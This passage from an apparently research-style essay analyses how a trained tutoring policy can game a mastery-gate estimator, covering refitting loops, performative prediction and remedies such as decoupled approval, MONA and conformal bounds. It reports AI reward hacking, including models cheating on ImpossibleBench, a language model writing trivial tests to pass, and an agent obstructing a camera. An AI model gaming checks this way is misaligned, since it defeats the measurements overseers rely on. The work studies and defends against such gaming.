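Opening the gate could easily be worth more. In the first section's invented example, a calculus lesson earned 3 points and an algebra lesson 1. With those values, opening the gate after three of the twenty lessons would be worth 34 extra points, and the push towards easy exercises would be almost three times as strong as with the reward for right answers. A gate that needed a longer run of right answers would give a weaker push at the start, because a tutor that had not yet learned the tactic would rarely open it.

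Training a model on approval rewards it for every further increase in approval, which can eventually make its outputs look strange. A policy that only has to meet a threshold can stop distorting the measurement once it passes, so its records may look more ordinary.

The cheating rates in ImpossibleBench should not carry over directly, because its tasks offer no honest way to pass, whereas a tutor can usually open its gate by teaching. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag the task, which suggests that an acceptable alternative makes a large difference. But a robot that can only scan a blocked corridor has no honest way to open its gate, and neither does a tutor whose student cannot learn algebra in the remaining lessons. Every opening in these cases is false, and the policy is in a situation closest to that of the models in ImpossibleBench.

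## What happens when the estimator is retrained on data the policy produced?

Developers often refit an estimator while the system is in use. Levin, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that companies refit Bayesian knowledge tracing easily and frequently, because a tutor's ordinary logs contain all the data needed. Experts set most of the parameters in earlier versions of the Cognitive Tutor, but in the current version, MATHia, the parameters often come from past answers.

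Refitting closes a loop. The policy chooses exercises and hints, which affect the students' answers. Developers fit new parameters to those answers, and the new parameters change how many right answers open the gate. In symbols, if φₖ stands for the estimator's parameters after k refits and πₖ for the policy in use at the time, then

φₖ₊₁ = best fit to the data that πₖ produces behind a gate using φₖ.

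The new gate applies to every student the estimator later assesses, including students who never received a hint.

### A refit that mistakes hints for knowledge

Suppose that nobody in a class knows or learns any algebra, but students get 60% of their answers right because of hints, and the records count these as ordinary right answers. Real tutoring software does something similar, though with weaker help. In 2021, MATHia gave full credit for a right answer after a first hint, which usually only restated the goal, whereas in 2005 the tutor had counted any initial hint request as a wrong answer.

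The developer fixes the slip probability at 0.1, caps the guess probability at 0.3, and chooses the starting estimate L₀ to match the average score:

0.9L₀ + 0.3(1 − L₀) = 0.6, so L₀ = 0.5.

The refitted model therefore estimates that half the class knows algebra. A guess probability below the cap would make the error worse, since at 0.2 the same equation gives L₀ = 0.57. The true values are L₀ = 0 and a guess probability of 0.6, but the cap excludes them, so the model can attribute any score above 30% only to knowledge. These limits are realistic. *Module 1*, a teaching case study, describes an analysis of 5,856 MATHia students from 2021–22 that capped the guess probability at 0.3 and the slip probability at 0.1.

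The order of the answers shows signs of a problem that the average doesn't. If half the class knew algebra, a student who got the first exercise right would have a 75% chance of getting the second right, and a student who got the first wrong would have a 37.5% chance. In the real class, the chance is 60% in both cases. Doroudi and Brunskill showed that full sequences of answers can usually distinguish models that predict the same average.

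Fitting to full sequences doesn't solve the problem if the cap stays in place. With three answers per student, the best fit still puts 43% of the class in the skilled state. If every student is in the same state, the sequences also can't show which state it is. Independent answers that are right 60% of the time fit equally well whether nobody knows algebra and the guess probability is 0.6, or everybody knows it and the slip probability is 0.4. Capping both probabilities at 0.5, as Pradhan and colleagues' package does, allows only the second explanation.

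The table shows how each fit would affect a gate at 0.95, assuming the estimator started with L₀ = 0.2. It leaves out the learning step.

| Estimator | L₀ | Guess | Slip | Right answers in a row that open the gate | Chance that a student with hints gets them at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 | 13% |
| Fitted to the average, guess capped at 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 22% |
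| Fitted to sequences of three, same cap | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 22% |
| Fitted to sequences, guess and slip capped at 0.5 | 1.00 | any | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Fitted to sequences, no cap on guess | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Never opens | 0% |

The uncapped fit in the last row is accurate for this class, but its gate would also stay shut for a student who joined later and did know algebra.

### Stable estimators and good ones

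Suppose the developer refits the estimator to the average score the next term, and the tutor gives the same hints. The average is still 60% and L₀ is still 0.5. The estimator has stopped changing and predicts the average score exactly, but none of the students it passes know any algebra.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the theory for such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(φ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters φ, and ℓ the loss, which measures how badly the model fits a data point z. A model is performatively stable if

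φ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; φ)] over φ, with z drawn from D(φ_S),

and performatively optimal if

φ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; φ)] over φ, with z drawn from D(φ).

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so refitting it changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that in general neither property implies the other. A developer can check stability by refitting one model on its own data, but checking optimality requires comparing that model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

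Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated refitting settles down. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the data pin the parameters down firmly

Each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, for example, ten refits shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. When ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, and refitting converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Otherwise, refitting may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

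Gates tend to cause abrupt changes of this kind. With a guess probability of 0.3 and a slip probability of 0.1, the tutor's gate opens after four right answers if L₀ is 0.41 and after three if L₀ is 0.42. A tiny change in the fit can therefore change the lessons a whole class receives and the next round of data.

Even a performatively optimal estimator could be wrong about what students know. A bank eventually learns who defaulted, but a tutor's records contain only students' answers, so the estimator's loss measures how well it predicts those answers. If the tutor gave away every solution, the answers would be perfectly predictable regardless of what the students knew.

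Calibration does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that developers can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to predictions, if the predictor may randomise. But in some cases these predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their error is at least as large as any alternative model would have on the data it would itself produce.

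### How the gate changes its own data

A mastery gate affects the data even if nobody trains a policy against it, because students stop practising when they pass. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek, in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, simulated students who learned exactly as Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes. When every student did 20 exercises, the fitted parameters were close to the true ones. When students stopped after three right answers in a row, the fitted probability that a student already knew the skill was 0.72 instead of 0.25, the learning rate 0.23 instead of 0.08, the slip probability 0.52 instead of 0.12, and the guess probability 0.15 instead of 0.30.

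Under the update equations, a gate set at 0.95 opens after four right answers in a row with the true parameters, but after any two with the refitted ones. A student who lacks the skill and guesses correctly at the true rate of 0.3 has a 0.8% chance of getting four right in a row and a 9% chance of getting two.

In principle, the stopping rule should not bias a fit to full sequences, because it depends only on recorded answers and so cancels out, as the robot's choices did in the corridor. The refitted parameters also predict that 39% of students get the first exercise right. The true figure is 44.5%, and the best fit to a large class would be closer. The fitting algorithm may have settled on a poor solution. This is a weakness of the usual fitting procedure, and Shchepakin and colleagues designed their constraints to reduce it.

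If students don't learn the way the model assumes, even the best-fitting parameters depend on how long they practice. Pelánek and colleagues also simulated students who improved gradually. With five exercises per student, the fitted slip probability was 0.29, and a wrong answer would divide the odds of mastery by about 3 under the fitted parameters. With 25 exercises, the slip probability was 0.03, and a wrong answer would divide the odds by about 26. A tutor that keeps practice short could therefore cause the next estimator to lower its mastery estimate less after a mistake.

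Testing the estimator on data its own system collected can hide such errors. In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek simulated 5,000 students and 200 questions on two skills. They compared a model that assigned every question to the right skill with one that assigned 50 questions to the wrong skill. When the flawed model chose the questions, the two predicted answers almost equally well, but the correct model did better on data collected in other ways.

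### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tests whether a learner will change its future data in ways its designers did not intend. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In another test, an agent can give up half a point now to gain one point at the next step. Its designers set it to count only immediate reward, so it should never make this trade.

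With ordinary training, learners almost never used either tactic. The behaviour appeared when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made it more common. The outer loop could favour learners that benefited from their own earlier sacrifices, even though each learner was trained without regard to the future.

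In three of five runs, Q-learning chose to pay 80–90% of the time even without an outer loop. An agent that pays now has probably also paid a step earlier, so the reward for the earlier payment tended to arrive as the agent paid again, and the algorithm partly credited that reward to the current payment.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to another. This reduced the behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, although up to 20% of actions were still sacrifices when ten learners faced replacement at every step.

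Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users, it provides no evidence of how large this effect is in real recommenders.

A company that tries several versions of a tutor each year and keeps the one with the best results runs a similar outer loop. If some versions happen to produce data that make the next gate easier to open, the company may select those versions even if no one trained a tutor to do this.

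### Estimators that age by themselves

A loss of accuracy over time does not prove that a policy caused it. Levin and colleagues trained detectors of "gaming the system" on 2005 records from the Cognitive Tutor and tested them on 2021 records from MATHia. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random stretch with gaming above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

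| Type of detector | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The simple decision tree, which resembled the original detector from 2008, still worked after 16 years. The other three had become useless, and XGBoost ranked the stretches in the wrong order more often than not. Only 31 of the 594 stretches from 2021 contained gaming, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops in performance for these three are too large to be due to chance.

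No policy had been trained to fool these detectors. Between 2005 and 2021, the tutor's interface, exercises and scoring of hints had changed, and so had the students. Levin and colleagues could not determine which change mattered most, but the old XGBoost detector relied heavily on the tutor's classification of errors, which had also changed. Developers rarely refit gaming detectors, because people first have to label new examples by hand. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting when a model's predictions are causing the drift in its data.

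### Reinforcement learning in an environment that responds

In performative prediction, the deployed model itself changes the data, so there is no separate policy. Performative reinforcement learning adds a policy, and the environment's rewards and transitions depend on which policy is in use, as they do when developers refit a tutor's gate after each term. A policy is stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy would earn more reward.

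Earlier guarantees of reaching such a policy required that small policy changes cause only small changes in the environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this condition is hard to verify and sometimes false. Mandal instead has the system pick a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A mixture is locally stable if small changes to its policies would bring no gain, and globally stable if no alternative policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture produces.

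Local stability is always achievable, even if the environment responds abruptly, and the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Mandal constructs a case in which global stability is impossible because every mixture falls short by at least a fixed amount. If the environment's transition probabilities vary only within a range ε_P, an algorithm can reduce the shortfall to a floor proportional to ε_P. Mandal proves that no algorithm that learns only from its own policies' experience can avoid such a floor.

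Stability concerns only reward, which is a problem for a gate. A tutor that gives generous hints and a gate loosened by those hints could form a stable pair, in which neither retraining the tutor nor refitting the estimator changes anything.

Three other recent papers cover neighbouring problems, but none analyses a gate that developers refit to the constrained policy's data. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the policy with the highest reward once the environment has responded to it. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) analyses an agent that refits its model of the world to data from its own behaviour, but leaves convergence to future work. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), the set of states from which the system will remain safe depends on the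 policy, but the safety limits are fixed functions of the state.

### Freezing the estimator or refitting it

A frozen estimator gives a policy a fixed target. If hints raise the estimate today, they will still do so after a million training episodes, so the policy has time to find the most effective ones. But engineers can examine the same fixed target, and the errors they find will not change. The policy also cannot loosen the gate for other students. The main drawback is that the estimator becomes less accurate as it ages, which Levin and colleagues' results show can be severe even without a policy that exploits the errors.

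Refitting can remove an error that a policy has learned to exploit. If developers fit the guess probability correctly at 0.6, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 1.5 instead of 3. Starting from L₀ = 0.2, a student then needs eleven right answers in a row to pass, so hints become much less useful to the tutor. But the new parameters are right only for a tutor that gives as many hints as before, and they hold back students who work without hints.

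Even an accurate refit can give the policy a new way around the constraint. Suppose a tutor spends one term setting open questions that students without the skill get right only 5% of the time. Developers correctly fit a guess probability of 0.05, so each right answer now multiplies the odds that a student has the skill by 18. With L₀ = 0.2, the gate opens after two right answers. The next term, the tutor switches to exercises that students without the skill get right 80% of the time, and 64% of these students pass by getting the first two right. Under the frozen gate from the first row of the earlier table, which requires four right answers, 41% would have passed by getting the first four right.

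To learn this tactic, a policy has to benefit in the second term from what it did in the first. Training provides that benefit if it continues across refits, but not if it ends at each one. An outer loop in which the company keeps whichever tutor did best over both terms can also provide it.

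## How can a gate be made harder to move, and how is that checked?

The policy can still move the estimate whether designers freeze the estimator or refit it. Designers can instead require more evidence before the gate opens, or take the evidence from a source that the policy does not control. They can also stop rewarding the policy in training for opening the gate, or build the estimator to treat the evidence as weaker than it looks. Each remedy has drawbacks, often for students who already know the material.

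### What a higher threshold achieves

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the required odds from 19 to 99. This helps a great deal if the evidence model is right. For the tutor whose starting estimate is 0.2, and leaving out the learning step, Ville's inequality limits the chance that a student without the skill ever passes to 1 in 396, down from 1 in 76.

If the evidence model is wrong, a higher threshold only delays the tutor. In the worked example, each easy exercise raises the log-odds by an average of 0.79 for a student without the skill. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 requires another 1.65 in log-odds, so the tutor needs about two more exercises. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 would require about five more.

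Higher thresholds could still be worthwhile for ordinary students, whose tutors are not trying to open the gate. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues tested this on the ALEKS platform in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. ALEKS gives 1 point for a right answer, or 2 if it directly follows another right answer, and takes away a point for a wrong one. From April 2023 to November 2024, the platform randomly set a threshold of 5 points for 5% of the topics that students started and a threshold of 3 points for another 5%. A student who makes no mistakes needs three right answers to reach 5 points and two to reach 3.

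The researchers used an extra question in a later progress test to measure what students retained. The platform chose the question's topic at random, and the answer had no effect on the student's results. Across 1.4 million answers, the higher threshold raised the share of correct answers by just under 3 percentage points in the first week and mostly by less than 2 points after that. After several weeks, students got about 60% right under either threshold. Students took 7.4 actions on average to master a topic under the higher threshold and 5.4 under the lower one.

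Students who began a topic with a wrong answer gained more, just over 4 points at first, but this gain also shrank with time. The extra practice may not explain all of the gain, because the students who met the higher threshold were probably slightly stronger to begin with. Students mastered 79% of the topics they started under the higher threshold and 81% under the lower one.

*Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun), an earlier study of the same platform, compared topics just above and just below the cutoff that normally decides which threshold applies. It found that the advantage largely disappeared after several weeks. The randomised experiment confirms that the benefit is small, but suggests that some of it lasts.

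*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, by Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion from correlational data. It used records from 543 students of Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor used in several African countries. Students who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, while those between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69%. The gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4 once the researchers adjusted for differences between students and between lessons. They recommend considering a threshold of 0.98, but acknowledge that students who reach it may just be better at both lessons. The other three outcomes were knowledge-tracing estimates, which can't independently show that students knew more.

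A threshold also does not specify how well a student must know the material. Pelánek, in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, points out that a mastery estimate mixes the degree of knowledge with the certainty of the estimate. In Pelánek's simulation, students improved in small steps, and Bayesian knowledge tracing with a threshold of 0.95 declared nearly all of them masters too early. The proposed alternative sets two thresholds and opens the gate when

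P(skill ≥ Tₘ) ≥ Tᵤ,

where Tₘ is the level of skill required and Tᵤ is the certainty required. This rule did much better in the simulation, but it had the exact parameters that had generated the data. Pelánek does not expect it to change many decisions in real systems and offers it mainly as a clearer way to think about thresholds. It would not stop a tutor from setting easy exercises, because both the level and the certainty still come from the evidence model.

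### Test items that the tutor neither chooses nor helps with

If the estimator ignores the tutor's exercises and hints, the tutor can't raise the estimate by making exercises easy or giving hints. The gate can use a separate set of test items, which another program picks and the student answers without help. The tutor's lessons then affect the estimate mainly through what the student has learned.

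The alternative is to keep using practice exercises and correct for the help, which is the purpose of context-dependent guess and slip values. This requires the designer to know how much every kind of help raises the chance of a right answer, including kinds that emerge later as the tutor is trained. With separate items, the designer only needs to know those items' guess and slip rates, and can measure them once.

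Testing takes some of the student's time. With a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1, a starting estimate of 0.2 and no learning step, a student who knows algebra passes a gate at 0.95 after about four items on average, and 73% of these students pass after the first three. This takes little time for one skill, but it adds up over a course with hundreds of topics. Withholding help only on test items avoids the harm to learning found in the trial of delayed hints.

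A tutor that can see the test items can still drill the student on the answers, just as Kupei's students memorised repeated questions. ALEKS has many versions of each problem type, chosen to be equally difficult, which makes memorising answers less useful. A tutor that decides when to give the test could also schedule it right after a worked example, while the student can still copy the steps. A fixed delay between the last lesson and the test would prevent this, although students would forget some of what they had learned.

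### Keeping the evidence from failed attempts

Separate test items do not help much if the student can keep taking the test and each attempt starts afresh. A student who guesses correctly 20% of the time passes a test of three items with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the estimator keeps the evidence from every attempt, the chance of ever passing is at most 1 in 76, however many attempts there are. This assumes that the student learns nothing between attempts and that the estimator gives no credit for learning.

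The learning step removes this protection even if nobody resets the estimate. In the worked example, it lets any run of three right answers open the gate, and a student with a 20% chance of guessing each item correctly has about a 62% chance of such a run in 150 items. That chance is higher than with 50 separate three-item tests, because a run can begin at the end of one test and finish in the next. Simple rules that count consecutive right answers have the same weakness because, as Pelánek notes, a single wrong answer discards all earlier answers.

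Removing the learning step makes the gate harder to pass for students who learn late. A student who got two of the first ten items right and then learned algebra would need twelve right answers in a row to pass, instead of three. If the student had answered 150 items at that success rate before learning algebra, they would need well over a hundred.

One compromise is to allow a fresh start but make each attempt harder than the last. On attempt number j, the evidence must raise the odds by a factor of

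76 × j(j + 1).

By Ville's inequality, a student without the skill passes attempt j with probability at most 1/(76j(j + 1)). These bounds add up to at most 1/76 over any number of attempts, because the sum of 1/(j(j + 1)) over all j is 1. Passing the first attempt takes four right answers in a row, the tenth seven, and the fiftieth nine. A student who learns late has to do a few more items, but old mistakes no longer count, and repeated guessing still almost never succeeds.

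### Removing the reward for an early opening

The remedies so far make the estimate harder to move but leave the policy with an incentive to move it. Other methods change the training to remove that incentive.

Jonathan Uesato and co-authors proposed decoupled approval in 2020, for agents that can corrupt the feedback they learn from. At each step, the policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out the first, a, while an overseer rates the second, a′. Suppose that the true rating is A(a′), and that carrying out a distorts whatever rating the overseer gives by an amount c(a). Training changes the policy in proportion to the average of

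∇log π(a′) × [A(a′) + c(a)],

where ∇log π(a′) is the direction that makes a′ more likely. Because a and a′ are independent, the distortion contributes the average of ∇log π(a′) multiplied by the average of c(a). The first of these is zero, since raising the probability of some actions means lowering that of others. An action that inflates ratings therefore gains nothing from the inflation, because the inflated rating goes to some other action.

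Uesato and co-authors showed that this works for a natural class of distortions, and reported that it also worked in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible. The method requires an overseer who can judge an action the agent never carried out. If the agent is a tutor, the overseer must judge whether an exercise would be useful before any student has tried it.

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed another approach, path-specific objectives. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning the agent should not use it as a means to an end. Training then rewards the agent only for those effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. If the mastery estimate is delicate, the tutor trains as though the gate opens when it would have under some default tutor.

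Suppose the gate in the first section's invented example opens after ten of the twenty lessons, whatever the tutor does. The tutor then earns 40 points with or without easy exercises, so it can no longer gain 12 points from the shortcut. But the gate also stops giving it a reason to teach algebra, because honest teaching had also worked by changing the estimate. A more selective version would block the effect of help on answers but keep the effect of knowledge. That requires a causal model that separates the two effects, and a designer who had one could use it to correct the estimator.

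A third method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, limits how far ahead training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the return with

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

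The tutor's shortcut closely fits what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return, with no single step enough alone. An easy exercise earns little without the calculus lesson, and the tutor can't give the calculus lesson without opening the gate. Ordinary training credits four very easy lessons with the 48 points of calculus that follow, while MONA credits each easy lesson only with its own point plus whatever approval the overseer gives it.

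In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, more thorough set. Over ten training runs, the MONA model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on the measure used in training but much higher on the separate tests. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice with its blocks, while the MONA agent scored once, as intended.

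The grid world resembles a gate in that one action corrupts a sensor and a later action benefits from the corruption. However, the sensor determined the reward, not which actions the agent could take. The incentive theorem should still apply to gates, because the objective excludes the later reward whether the agent reaches it through a sensor or a gate.

The main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. For example, a tutor could not discover that an unusual exercise prepares students well for calculus unless the overseer already thought so. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy approval can work well. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

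The overseer's approval of an action must not depend on what happens afterwards. The experiments showed that if it does, multi-step hacking can return even when training is short-sighted. An overseer who rated each exercise by how much the mastery estimate rose afterwards would directly reward easy exercises. Under MONA, the agent also still has a reason to choose single actions that only look useful to the overseer. The gate will still open by mistake at its ordinary rate, and a tutor that has no reason to open it early will still use it when that happens.

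### Assuming the worst about the evidence

A gate can also allow for the largest error the policy could cause, as the robot filter with a proven error bound does. The tutor's gate would use the highest guess rate that any available exercise or hint can produce.

If that rate is 0.8 and the slip rate is 0.1, a right answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a wrong answer halves them. For a student without the skill who gets a share p of answers right, the average factor is

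1.125p + 0.5(1 − p),

which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.8. Ville's inequality therefore applies to any mixture of exercises, and such a student ever passes with probability at most 1 in 76, however the tutor was trained. (The learning step has to go here too.)

Limiting how the policy can influence the evidence takes far fewer exercises than leaving it free and assuming the worst. Under the worst-case assumption, even a perfect student has to give 37 right answers in a row, and a student who knows algebra but slips 10% of the time needs about 120 exercises on average. If the estimator counts only exercises with a guess rate of 0.3 or less, four right answers in a row are enough, and the student who slips needs about six exercises on average.

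When the worst-case error is unknown, a designer has to estimate the error from past cases. Conformal methods do this with very few assumptions. The designer collects cases in which the truth later became known, calculates the estimator's error in each, and finds a bound that contains, for example, 95% of the errors. With a small correction for sample size, the error in a new case has at least a 95% probability of falling within the bound. This guarantee requires the new case to come from the same process as the old ones.

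A policy trained behind the gate can break that requirement. The robot in the earlier example has a position error of 10 cm in well-lit rooms and 60 cm in a dark corridor. If the corridor accounts for 4% of the calibration drives, the 95% bound can be 10 cm, because it is allowed to exclude the worst 5%. If the policy learns to always take the corridor, the error will exceed the bound on every drive.

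Calculating a separate bound for each place or kind of action removes this weakness. Each category then needs at least 19 cases for a 95% bound and 99 for a 99% bound. The policy can still exploit differences within a category, such as one dark corner in an otherwise well-lit corridor.

Another option is to adjust the bound during use. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the system becomes more cautious after every miss and slightly less cautious after every success:

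αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target share of misses, αₜ is the share that the current bound aims for, γ sets how quickly it adjusts, and missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The long-run share of misses approaches α whatever produces the cases, even a policy that selects for errors. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, the share over 10,000 cases is within one percentage point of the target.

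This covers data that the policy selects, but using it for a gate also requires the system to learn the true error after each case, which for a tutor means giving students an independent test. The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases, so the misses could be concentrated in those where the gate opens. Counting only openings as cases would fix that, but the system would learn about each false opening only after it had happened, which may be acceptable if the result is a premature calculus lesson but not if it is a collision.

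### Testing the students whom the gate passed

The most direct check is to measure the hidden state some other way after the gate has opened. For a tutor, a random sample of students who pass could answer a new algebra question without help. ALEKS already collects this kind of data through its extra questions.

The answers must be converted into a share of students who know the skill, because some students guess and some slip. If a share k of the tested students know algebra, the expected share of right answers is

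0.9k + 0.2(1 − k)

for an item with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. A gate that works as designed, with k = 0.95, should produce 86.5% right answers. In the earlier example of the tutor with easy exercises, 74% of the openings after three answers were false, so only about 38% of the answers would be right.

One such measurement isn't enough, because students may answer wrongly because they have forgotten the topic, not because the gate opened too early. On ALEKS, students got 70% to 80% of the extra questions right soon after mastering a topic and about 60% some weeks later, although no policy had been trained to get them through. The check should compare students who passed before the policy was trained with students who passed afterwards, using the same items, the same delay and the same frozen estimator. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a lower share of right answers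 in the second group would suggest that training had made the gate less reliable.

Detecting a complete failure takes few students, but detecting a moderate one takes more. If training lowered the share of passing students who know algebra from 95% to 85%, the share of right answers would fall only from 86.5% to 79.5%. The designers would need about 450 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

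The comparison should include only students who passed, because an average over all students can hide a large rise in false openings. If a tenth of students pass and the share of false openings among them rises from 5% to 50%, the estimator's error rate over all students rises by only 4.5 percentage points. The designers should also report how many students passed, because a policy that opens the gate twice as often causes twice as many false openings even if their share stays the same.

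The test must be kept out of training. If a company uses the test results to choose between versions of its tutor, the choice starts to favor whatever raises the scores, including coaching for the test. Using new test items for each comparison would limit this.

### Testing the policy with other estimators

Tests on students are slow, so designers also check policies in simulation. A simulation can't reveal false openings if it treats the gate's estimate as the student's knowledge, as MC-CPO's does.

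In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) address a similar problem in choosing teaching policies. Researchers often use the same model of how students learn both to derive a policy and to predict how well it will work, which can overestimate its value. The matrix has a row for each policy and a column for each of several plausible student models. A policy that does well under every model is more likely to do well with real students than one that does well only under the model it came from.

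In *MOCHI*, Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky applied the method to data from 86 students in a university programming course. One of their policies used Bayesian knowledge tracing to pick the question that would raise the predicted test score most. They compared this policy with choosing questions at random, using three student models, two of them neural networks, and two ways of turning a model's estimates into a test score. The table gives the policy's lead over random questions in percentage points.

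| Model used to simulate students | Lead, ridge regression | Lead, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Dynamic Key-Value Memory Network | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The policy's lead was largest under the model it used and smaller under the other two. No policy was best in every column, so there was no overall winner. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness of the method, since nobody knows how many models are enough and a new one could always reverse the result. But the matrix was still useful as a warning, because it showed that the gain depended mostly on one model.

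A good result in every column is weaker evidence. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill later used the matrix to choose a policy for a fractions tutor, and most of the student models predicted a gain of at least one point on a 16-point test. In an experiment with 220 fourth and fifth graders, those with the new policy averaged 7.97 points and the comparison group averaged 8.12. All the models estimated the time each problem takes from older data. The new policy started with problems that pupils in that data had usually reached after a lot of other practice, so pupils took longer on them than the models predicted. All the models shared this error, so comparing their predictions could not reveal it.

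Estimating a policy's value from old records, without simulating students, can also mislead. In a student project for a Stanford course, Bora found that a training method meant to be conservative changed only about 11% of a tutoring policy's choices but raised its estimated value by 60%. Bora attributes the increase to evaluation errors that grew as the policy became more deterministic, so using a conservative training method did not make the evaluation conservative.

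Designers can check a gate this way by training a policy behind one estimator and then running other estimators on the same records. In the earlier example, the tutor's estimator gave a student 0.97 after three right answers to easy exercises, while an estimator with the true guess rate gave 0.48. Such a gap would be a clear sign of trouble. To reveal it, at least one estimator must use information that the gate's estimator ignores, such as which exercises came with hints. If all the estimators treated hinted answers as ordinary ones, they would make the same error and the comparison would miss it.

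### An experiment with a known true state

None of these checks establishes whether training causes a policy to move an estimate, because nobody can observe a real student's hidden state. A simulation can record that state separately from the estimate. The experiment below uses the tutor from the worked example, whose calculations give a rough idea of what to expect.

Each simulated student either knows algebra or does not, and 20% know it at the start. The tutor has twenty steps. An ordinary exercise teaches a student the skill with probability 0.1, and a student without the skill answers it correctly 20% of the time. An assisted exercise teaches nothing but raises that 20% to 80%. A student with the skill gets either kind wrong 10% of the time (the slip rate). A calculus lesson earns 3 points, whether or not the student can follow it, and an exercise earns 1. The gate opens when the estimate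 reaches 0.95, and the estimator stays frozen. The policy receives the estimate but not the true state, and it trains with the mask in place.

Four versions of the experiment would separate the possible causes:

| Version | What determines whether the gate opens | Who chooses the assisted exercises | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The true state | The policy | How the policy behaves when only teaching works |
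| B | An estimator that records help and allows for it correctly | The policy | False openings with a correct model |
| C | An estimator that treats all exercises as ordinary | A coin toss before each exercise | The effect of random error |
| D | The same estimator as in C | The policy | The effect of error that the policy can select |

The main result is the share of gate openings that are false, before and after training. In version B, it should stay at or below 5%, apart from sampling error. The estimates for versions C and D cover only gates that open after the first three answers, and they ignore any learning during those answers. The share would be about 41% in version C. In version D, it would be about 74% if the policy always chose assisted exercises and about 4% if it never did. Later openings would change these figures, so the researchers should calculate the exact predictions before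 training.

Subtracting the false openings in version C from those in version D gives the effect of selection. If D has no more false openings than C after training, the policy did not find or use the shortcut. Each version needs many training runs with different random seeds, because a policy has to try the tactic by chance before training can reinforce it.

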